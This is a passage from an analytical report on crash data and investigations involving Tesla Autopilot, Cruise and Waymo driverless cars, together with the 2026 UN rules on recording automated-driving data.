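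A car can detect an obstacle without predicting that it will hit it. Tesla maintained that its emergency braking was designed for hazards in the car's own lane and that the Tahoe was outside that lane. Moore conceded that he had never conclusively said the emergency brakes should have triggered. The two sides also disagreed about whether McGee had disabled the emergency braking by pressing the accelerator. The planned path through the Tahoe counts against Tesla's argument about lanes, though a path planner and an emergency braking system may use different tests for danger.

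Smith told the jury that the video was "amazingly helpful" to Tesla because it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. McGee had acknowledged that he had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, used the same video to argue that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both arguments can be right, since a driver and a car can each have had the chance to prevent a crash. A recording of what each could have done doesn't determine how to divide the blame.

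Tesla's longer-term records supported the jury's view in a way that a few seconds of crash data could not have. In the three months McGee owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and using Autopilot again. The plaintiffs could therefore argue that Tesla had recorded his misuse without effectively restricting it.

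### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, as Marquette University Law School (2025) reports. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

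The missing data may have affected the verdict as well as the evidence. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) complained that the plaintiffs had called three witnesses only to discuss its handling of the data. Bloom had ruled that this conduct could not justify punitive damages, because it came after the crash and did not cause it. But she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective. Tesla said this was irrelevant to the design of the car and had inflamed the jury. It also pointed out that Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' main expert on liability, had told the press she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

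Tesla has an interest in this account, but the verdict does not show how much of the $200 million reflects the design of Autopilot, so the award is weak evidence about the software. It is better evidence of the risk a company takes when it says that crash data do not exist and someone else then finds them.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups filed a brief urging the court to vacate the verdict. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in a separate brief that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*,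 2026). The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, had a detailed recording of its crash and found it within hours. A woman was crossing a downtown San Francisco street against the signal. She had passed through the lane of a driverless Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her back into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car had barely begun to brake when it hit her, and the Nissan's driver fled.

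Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators after the crash. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents for its *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent wrote the technical appendix, which explains why the car began to move again after it had stopped.

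The car stopped with the woman underneath it. Its software had registered a collision but placed the impact on the side of the car, because it had lost accurate track of her position once she was on the ground. The car would have stayed where it was after a frontal collision, but after a side collision of this kind it was supposed to pull over and clear the lane. It set off towards the kerb, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). It stopped when its left rear wheel, which was on her leg, turned at a different speed from the other wheels and the software registered a fault.

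One of the car's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them as part of a person. Having lost track of the pedestrian the car had just hit, it planned a manoeuvre as if the space under the car were empty. The software in the Tempe crash had made a related error, discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions while she was still walking. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

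Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November 2023. It said that with the new version, the car would have remained stationary after the collision, preventing the dragging that added to the woman's injuries. Cruise did not claim that the update would have prevented the first impact, whereas Uber claimed that revised software would have avoided the Tempe crash altogether.

### What Cruise told regulators

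Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew by the morning after the crash that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise staff met city officials, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and NHTSA that day. They planned to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, expecting officials to see it in the video. In several of the meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video.

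The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it footage only up to the first stop. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video, and Quinn Emanuel concluded that it had at least tried to. Whichever version is right, officials who never noticed the dragging could not have asked about it, whereas a regulator with its own copy of the video could have watched it again.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, an omission that connection problems do not explain. The clip it showed journalists also ended before the car moved off again. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting the impression that their car, not the Nissan, had caused the accident. Their account of the first impact was largely accurate, but it was misleading because it omitted what the car did next.

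Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It said the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that anyone had intended to deceive regulators. That conclusion now looks generous to the companies, which had commissioned the firm's report. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions.

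NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million for the incomplete reports, and the California Public Utilities Commission had fined it $112,500. The fines, about $2.1 million altogether, were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. The DMV suspended them three weeks after the crash, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise soon halted driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

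### Who should hold the record

One reason carmakers want to control crash data is that competitors can learn from a detailed log how the driving software works. The NTSB acknowledged in 2017 that manufacturers have a strong proprietary interest in data they use to improve later systems. But confidentiality only justifies restricting who may read a file. It doesn't justify letting the company keep the only copy. Courts can enforce such restrictions. Bloom, for instance, issued her order on the snapshot under seal, and it became public later.

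Privacy is another reason for limits. The Key Largo snapshot included images of Benavides Leon shortly before she died. The type of memory card in the Williston car typically kept a record of the vehicle's whole life, which could reveal years of a driver's habits. Investigators seldom need all of that, so a rule could limit release to data from the minutes around a crash.

The companies' argument about expertise is harder to answer, because outsiders may misread a company's variables, and even the NTSB relied on company engineers in Tempe. But relying on a company's experts is also risky. In the Cruise meetings, officials needed someone to point out what mattered in the video, and the people best placed to do so kept quiet. Investigators can get technical help from a company and still keep their own copy of the data, so that other experts can check the company's interpretation.

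At present, what a company hands over may depend on who asks. After another fatal Tesla crash with a truck, in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, Tesla gave the NTSB an EDR report, detailed logs and video. Less than two months later, Riso was investigating a death in the same state. He testified that he tried to get the Autopilot data from Tesla but never received them, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial*. The NTSB's 2017 recommendation might not have helped him, because it guaranteed access only to federal investigators and regulators.

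Security is another reason to limit access, since attackers can use the same openings as investigators. Greentheonly, whose recovery method Tesla called "unconventional and untested", says the company has since tightened its controls and he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. If those controls had been in place in 2019, the plaintiffs might have had no way to disprove Tesla's claim that it had no snapshot. Cryptographic protection need not prevent outsiders from checking such claims if someone besides the manufacturer also holds a key.

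No single reform would have solved all of these problems. Mandatory recording, which the NTSB wanted after the Williston crash, would help where a car saves too little data, but Tesla and Cruise already had more than any American rule required. In Key Largo, an independent copy made soon after the crash would have spared the plaintiffs years of argument. In San Francisco, regulators needed both the file and a complete written account of its contents. Private or commercially sensitive data can also leak from each extra copy, so regulators must protect the files they receive as carefully as the manufacturer does.

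For now, owners may have to preserve the evidence themselves. Mike Nelson, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), advises Tesla drivers to tell their insurer to keep a wrecked car until someone has worked out what happened. The insurer will probably write the car off, and the car may contain the only copy of the data outside the company's control.

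## Waymo in Austin and Santa Monica in 2026: remote advice and claims about a human driver

In January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, after a human adviser in Michigan gave it a wrong answer. The same month, another of its driverless cars hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB released a preliminary report on each incident in March but had not determined a probable cause for either by September, so its account of the facts could still change. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report on the buses to take 12 to 24 months.

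### Austin, 12 January

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended both stop arms, the hinged signs on the driver's side. The road has no median, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

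Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. After stopping, the Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance, the service through which a human elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice. The prompt read, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus, this time on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, the vehicle behind it followed, and no one was hit.

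The NTSB lists the events in order but gives a time only for the first. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing vehicles prompted the car to send its question. The NTSB doesn't connect the two events, but the connection is plausible because driving software might treat other drivers' behaviour as evidence that a bus isn't signalling. Checking this would require Waymo's log.

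### The agent's half of the record

The car's log could show that the car stopped, sent a question, received "No" and set off. An explanation based on that log might accurately describe what the software did without explaining why the remote agent gave the wrong answer, which is the main thing an investigator wants to know.

The wording of the prompt makes the agent's reply harder to explain, because it combined two questions, whether the object was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could answer either. The agent might also have misread the prompt, seen a poor image or pressed the wrong button, and the car would have received the same reply. Waymo would need a different fix in each case. A mandatory recorder in the car wouldn't show which of these happened unless someone also saved what was on the agent's screen.

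Timing may also have affected the agent's reply. A flashing light is dark part of the time, so it can look switched off in a still image. If video reached Michigan late, the agent may have been judging a scene that had already changed. An investigator needs the times of the prompt, the images, the reply and the car's first movement, measured on synchronized clocks. The NTSB's preliminary report contains none of these times and doesn't describe what the agent saw.

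Almost six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo for this kind of evidence about previous incidents. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency demanded all video of any remote assistance, and the car's own video from at least 30 seconds before each potential violation to at least 30 seconds after. Waymo also had to show the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users alongside the video, and briefly explain each decision. For cars with nobody on board, the agency asked when the system requested help but did not separately ask when the answer arrived, though the video might show that.

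School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey in which Waymo and its competitors all refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Each company sets its own limit on the delay between car and agent. But the car in Austin had already stopped and did not have to act within a tenth of a second, so there was time to compare the agent's answer with what the car's cameras detected, or to ask a second agent.

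That kind of check would also help against attackers. Nothing suggests that anyone attacked the car in Austin, but a "No" forged by a network intruder could leave the same entry in the car's log as an agent's honest mistake. Investigators could tell them apart only by comparing the car's log with a separate record of what the agent actually sent.

### From the first evaluation to the recall

By the time of the January incident, Waymo had already explained why its cars were passing school buses and said it had fixed the problem. The federal investigation began with an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the other side. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October after seeing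 a media report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it highly likely there had been other such incidents.

Waymo explained the cause in its December recall notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed a software release that changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the ADS could classify the car as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road.

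Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed new software on all 3,067 affected cars so that they would prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. The formal recall came after all the cars had been updated.

The Austin school district was unconvinced, and in a letter dated 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), its lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five had occurred after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. These five are weak evidence against the fix, since some cars didn't receive it until 17 November.

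The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

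The incidents continued, and the district had counted 24 by the middle of January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The incident on East Oltorf Street happened eight weeks after Waymo said the last car had received the new software.

In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency will assess whether the recall remedy was adequate and determine what caused the incidents that followed it. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but opening it does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed.

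### What Waymo's explanation was worth

NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, but this doesn't show that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period after it could be several times as long. Most of the incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if the rate of violations was much lower. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that outsiders can't calculate the rate because NHTSA marked the total count as confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging if true, but a violation can lead to a citation only if someone notices it.

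Waymo's explanation was specific enough to test because it named a software release, the part of the system that had changed and the mistaken conclusion that followed. If it was complete, the incidents should have begun after the mid-September deployment and ended by 17 November. Waymo dated the first known case to 22 September, which fits, although that date came from its own monitoring. However, the incidents continued after November.

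The explanation may still be correct about the fault that Waymo's engineers found, but on 12 January the car drove on after a human agent wrongly answered "No", and the recall report doesn't mention remote assistance. Software that no longer accounts for the risk of obstructing the bus would not protect against a wrong answer from an agent. The autumn figures also leave room for other causes, since Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault while the district had counted 19 violations in Austin alone, though a violation recorded by the district may not be equivalent to a citation.

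Replaying the recordings could show how many of the autumn incidents Waymo's explanation covers. Engineers would run the old and new software on the recording of each incident. If the old version starts moving and the new one waits, the explanation holds for that incident. If both start moving, something else was wrong. NHTSA's December request covered any such simulations, as well as an account of each incident, so the agency had grounds to check Waymo's general explanation case by case.

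Koopman raised another problem before the NTSB published anything. If the violations were new in autumn 2025, Waymo's cars had driven their earlier millions of miles on different software, so those miles could not show that the new version was safe around school buses. Waymo's explanation implies the same thing, since it attributes the violations to a single release. It would mean that the older software was not at fault, but also that the company's safety record is weaker evidence about future releases.

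*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in late November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars after some entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The second fault looks like the one with school buses, where the car stops and then goes too soon. The causes may be unrelated, but a regulator could reasonably ask Waymo how its software decides when a stopped car may move again in any situation, not just near school buses.

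Until the recall query is finished, Waymo's account is best treated as a well-specified hypothesis that explains some of the incidents. Others could challenge it because Austin's school buses have cameras that film vehicles passing their stop arms. The cameras have recorded thousands of violations this school year, most of them by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. The footage can prove that a car passed a bus, but only Waymo has the data to explain why.

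### Santa Monica, 23 January

Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica at about 8:30 in the morning. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) puts the Waymo car's speed at 17 mph. The car braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

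The speed limit there was 25 mph. The car had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. The NTSB doesn't give the car's speed as it left that zone.

Waymo published its own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), within days. The company said the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said this difference demonstrated the "material safety benefit" of its system.

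### The modelled human driver

Waymo's post doesn't name the model or list its inputs. The company's established model at the time was NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", which Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. Engineers reconstruct the scene, including the path of the other road user, and replace the ADS with a simulated human driver at the same position and speed. The model calculates when this driver would respond and how hard they would brake or swerve, and the simulation gives the speed of any impact.

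The response time varies because people respond faster when a danger develops suddenly than when it builds up slowly. Waymo fitted a straight line relating response time to how quickly the conflict developed in real crashes and near-crashes. Waymo chooses how strict the comparison is, because moving this line up or down is, as *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) notes, like choosing a slower or faster percentile of human drivers.

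The model is demanding in one way, because it is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no driver is so consistently attentive. The four researchers, who all worked for Waymo, tested the model on 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated human avoided 10 of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 12.

In another respect the model is lenient, because it copies everything the ADS did before the conflict began, including its speed. If the car approached a hazard too fast, the simulated human does too. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to measure only last-moment reactions. Waymo didn't mention it in its post about Santa Monica.

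### How the assumptions change the answer

Let v be the car's speed, D its distance from the girl's path when she comes into view, t the time before the brakes begin to work and a the deceleration. The car covers a distance vt before it slows, which leaves D − vt for braking:

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(D − vt))

A car travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) and braking hard, at 7 m/s², needs 3.6 m to slow to 6 mph and 1.3 m to slow to 14 mph. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2.3 m difference in 0.3 seconds. If both drivers brake equally hard, Waymo's comparison therefore implies that its car began braking about 0.3 seconds before an attentive human would have, which is quite believable for a computer.

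However, the human driver's impact speed is very sensitive to the inputs. Suppose the girl came into view 6 m ahead, a distance chosen only for illustration. The driver would hit her at 14 mph if they began braking 0.61 seconds later. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption about the human driver | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 17 mph, brakes after 0.61 s, sees her at 6 m, 7 m/s² | 14 mph |
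| Brakes 0.2 s sooner | 9 mph |
| Brakes 0.2 s later | 17 mph |
| Sees her 2 m earlier | 7 mph |
| Brakes at 9 m/s² | 13 mph |
| Approaches at 15 mph | 10 mph |
| Approaches at 12 mph | No impact |

Some of these changes favour Waymo, because a driver who took a full second to respond would have hit the girl without slowing. But a driver who had noticed a line of cars dropping off children might have been going more slowly or had a foot over the brake.

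The same formula applies to the Waymo car, and the result doesn't depend on the invented 6 m. Braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. So by Waymo's figures, if the car had been travelling at 15 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance, and had responded and braked in the same way, it would have stopped before reaching her.

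The girl was crossing from the car's left, and the car hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost got past. Even a fraction of a second's delay might have been enough for the car to miss her.

None of this shows that the car was breaking the law, since 17 mph was well below the limit at that spot. Waymo's counterfactual covers only what would have happened if an attentive human had been driving at 17 mph when the girl appeared. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the agency will investigate whether the car used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo's model can't help answer that, because it takes the car's speed as given. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* also considers it unclear whether the car should have been more cautious.

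In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, or Reference Driver, a model that can simulate a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids getting into a conflict. The company developed it with Delft University of Technology and released the research code for non-commercial use. Outsiders could use that code to check a claim like the one about Santa Monica if Waymo also published the reconstruction of the scene. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the paper behind the model, discloses that four of its authors worked for Waymo and that the company funded part of the university's research, so the test would not be entirely independent.

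### What the crash report left out

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The Order worked well for alerting the agency to the Santa Monica crash. Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the day it happened and filed the required report five days later, the same day NHTSA opened its evaluation.

The crash report works less well as an explanation. Waymo writes the narrative itself, and Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces the one for Santa Monica. According to that narrative, a pedestrian emerged from behind an SUV, the car braked hard, and its front made contact with the pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. Other fields give the weather, the software version and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for.

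The narrative doesn't mention that the pedestrian was a child or that there was a school nearby, and the public version has the street names removed. It also omits the 17 mph. The only speed in the published copy is 6 mph, so a reader could easily think the car had been crawling before it braked. The report contains nothing about when the software detected the girl, what path it predicted for her or whether it had slowed for the school. Platform Aeronaut's copy of another Waymo report, from May 2025, is missing some text because that text might contain confidential business information.

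According to the NTSB, a remote agent in Novi called 911 after the collision and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. Waymo wrote in its public post that "we called 911" and that the car moved to the side of the road, but did not mention that a human had directed it. Who decides that a car may move after hitting someone is an important safety question after the Cruise crash in San Francisco, in which the car dragged a woman while pulling over. NHTSA has said it will examine Waymo's response after the impact.

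The Order has a larger gap, because it covers only crashes and the cars in Austin and Atlanta didn't hit anyone. In its information request to Waymo, NHTSA had to ask separately for video of incidents that the Order didn't require the company to report. If a driverless car passes a school bus while children are boarding, the company may be the only one to know unless a camera or a bystander catches it.

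## The 2026 United Nations rule on what a self-driving car must record

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for vehicles that do all of their own driving. The rules require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). In Tempe and San Francisco, investigators had detailed data because Uber and Cruise had chosen to save it. In countries that apply the new rules, manufacturers will have to save a minimum record, including for some incidents without a crash.

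### Two texts with different legal force

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the rules on 24 June as two texts with much the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where no authority approves a car before sale.

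Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement object within six months of the notice. It will not bind a country that has objected or has given notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a wait of roughly one month, which doesn't fit this procedure.

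GTR 26 has no direct force in any country. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start work on adding all or part of such a regulation to its own law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. MEMA (2026), an association of American vehicle suppliers, told NHTSA that the United States would need a new federal safety standard. So far the agency has taken the smaller step of collecting comments on new voluntary guidance, which may have chapters on data recording, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The comment period began in July and runs until July 2027, so American robotaxis could operate for years without a mandatory DSSAD.

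Both texts regulate the manufacturer as well as the car. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. It must also monitor its cars on the road and report serious incidents. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, told NHTSA that under the draft of GTR 26 these reports would include root causes. The manufacturer therefore still writes the explanation, as Waymo did after its cars passed school buses, but a regulator can check that explanation against the recorder's data.

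### Events and time series

The recorder provisions came from a guidance document that the drafters moved into an annex of the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. A DSSAD (Data Storage System for Automated Driving) keeps a permanent list of events and makes a detailed recording when something triggers it.

| Part of the record | When the car adds to it | What it holds |
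|---|---|---|
| Event list | The ADS starts or stops driving, leaves the conditions it can handle, asks a human to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or fallback, or detects a collision or severe fault | The type of event and its time |
| Time series | A trigger occurs, such as a collision or a fallback | Vehicle motion, sensor information, detected objects, camera images, and the ADS's use of brakes, lights and signals |

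The draft originally left blank whether images were compulsory. A correction dated 16 April, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made them mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. The drafters changed the data recording specifications again before the June vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The 14-second window therefore comes from the April draft, and the binding figure is in the adopted annex.

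Seven seconds would have been long enough for some of the earlier cases. Uber's radar first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. In Santa Monica, the Waymo car was travelling at 7.6 m/s, so 7 seconds would cover about 53 m of its approach, including the point about 12 m before the crash site where it left the 15 mph zone. A speed record of the same length would supply a figure missing from the NTSB's preliminary report. But NHTSA found 5 seconds too short for some crashes and chose 20 for the American EDR. A 7-second record would miss a mistake that a driving system made 10 seconds before a crash and show only the consequences.

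The recording may also end too soon. The Cruise car in San Francisco stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then moved towards the kerb, dragging her. If a car moves again more than 7 seconds after the first impact, the images won't show it unless that movement triggers another recording. In September 2026, Britain said the UN group still had to settle the question of recording after a "mitigated risk condition", the stop at the end of a fallback.

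The April draft would not have helped explain the Key Largo crash, however long its recording window. Regulation No. 185 applies only to the automated driving systems of cars, buses, goods vehicles and some small four-wheelers, and Tesla's Autopilot was a driver-assistance system.

### Near misses

A collision is an easy trigger to justify, but investigators can also learn from crashes that almost happened. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists two proposals from the European Commission in December 2025 for a trigger based on time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nothing changes:

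time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car closing at 13.4 m/s on a stationary queue 40 m ahead has a time to collision of 3 seconds. It can still stop in time by braking gently, at about 2.2 m/s². If the threshold is 3 seconds, the car will save a recording at many ordinary traffic lights. The car will fail to record some near misses if the threshold is much lower.

The Commission later presented research on how well such measures work, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of human drivers. Time to collision scored 0.832 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With that score, if one crash and one stretch of normal driving were picked at random, the normal driving would look more dangerous about one time in six. The distance to the vehicle ahead did slightly better, at 0.883. Because normal driving is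 far more common than crashing, either measure could fill a recorder with harmless events.

The UN group left near misses to a second phase of work. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it was still trying in March 2026 to clarify what the term meant and what recording near misses would contribute to safety. Lorries and buses pose a similar problem. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a submission from the carmakers' and suppliers' associations, argues that the sudden-deceleration trigger in the rule for heavy vehicles' EDRs is too sensitive for recordings that a vehicle must keep for months. The industry would instead rely on a detected collision, supplemented by airbag systems or a new trigger.

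Even a good near-miss trigger would probably not have started a recording when the Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a school bus, because nothing was in the car's path and there was no approaching collision to measure. The event list would show that the ADS was driving, which nobody disputed. Catching such violations would require triggers for particular situations, such as passing a stop arm. But a stop-arm trigger would also fail if the car misclassified the bus as not signalling. Triggering a recording with every prompt to a remote agent could be more useful, because the car can detect its own requests for help.

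### Comparing what the car detected, requested and did

The British government paid the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), a research company, to work out what the time series should contain. According to Chen and Hynd, TRL listed the data available in an automated vehicle, then asked collision investigators which items they needed and which would only be nice to have. It drafted a specification for each essential item, trying to keep the burden on manufacturers low, and checked it against existing standards to see whether cars could supply the data. Finally, it tested the list on plausible incidents to see whether the data would let an investigator work out what had happened.

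Their method is to look for inconsistencies between what the ADS planned, what the car did and what the manufacturer had claimed in its safety case. The table gives four possible records of a motorway crash in which a self-driving car hits a stopped lorry, or brakes hard for one and is hit from behind.

| Detected objects | Camera images | Braking requested | Actual braking | Where to investigate |
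|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | Lorry | Hard | Weak | Brakes, road surface, or interference with the command |
| Lorry | Lorry | None | None | Prediction or planning |
| Nothing | Lorry | None | None | Perception, or an attack that hides objects |
| Lorry | Empty road | Hard | Hard | A false detection, or sensor spoofing |

The last two diagnoses depend on the images, because the software's list of detected objects is wrong in both. An investigator can compare that list with the scene in the images, so the same data help to explain ordinary failures and to detect attacks. The comparison has limits, because something that deceives the cameras will also appear in the images, and at night the images may show less than a human or a lidar could detect.

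A mismatch narrows the search for the cause but doesn't identify it. In Uber's crash, the object list would have contained the hazard, but the ADS didn't brake for it. An investigator could see that within minutes and would know that the radar and lidar had worked. The record would not show why the software failed to brake. The NTSB needed Uber's internal data and engineers to learn that.

There may also be no mismatch. According to Waymo, its car in the Santa Monica crash detected the girl promptly, requested hard braking and braked hard. An investigator would still have to decide whether 17 mph was a sensible speed, which requires comparing the car's behaviour with a standard. The draft of GTR 26 called for driving at least as good as that of a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that nobody has defined how to measure this. The objection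 is reasonable, because the results from Waymo's simulated human driver depend heavily on its assumptions.

### Whether to record the plan

According to Chen and Hynd, the recorder stores the operator's status and actions, the surroundings, the health of the system, and the ADS's use of brakes, lights and signals. Their account doesn't include the paths the software predicted for other road users or the manoeuvres it considered and rejected. An investigator would learn what the ADS detected and did, but would have to infer its reasoning.

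Other British advice was more demanding. Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, quote the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, as recommending that decision-making systems be "available, and able, to be interrogated post-incident". The laboratory also wanted automated decisions to be explainable, and key data to be stored from before, during and after an accident. Omeiza and Kunze complain that the consultation paper containing this advice gave no further detail on what the advice would require.

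An investigator can use a fixed record to look up whether the ADS requested braking, but not to find out whether it would have braked if it had labelled the object a pedestrian. To find that out, the investigator would have to replay the sensor data through the exact version of the software the car was running.

There are good reasons not to put planning data in a standard recorder. The rules are meant to apply to any technology, but a compulsory "predicted path" field is suited to modular systems, which have a separate prediction stage. An end-to-end model may not produce a predicted path. A manufacturer required to fill in the field anyway might add a component that generates a plausible path after the fact, which would make the record look more informative than it was. In October 2026, Japan warned the UN group more broadly that end-to-end systems make it harder to reproduce incidents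 and find their root causes. It proposed that the group first identify the issues and then consider requirements specific to these systems.

Confidentiality is another reason, since a standard format would make predicted paths and rejected plans easier for competitors to read.

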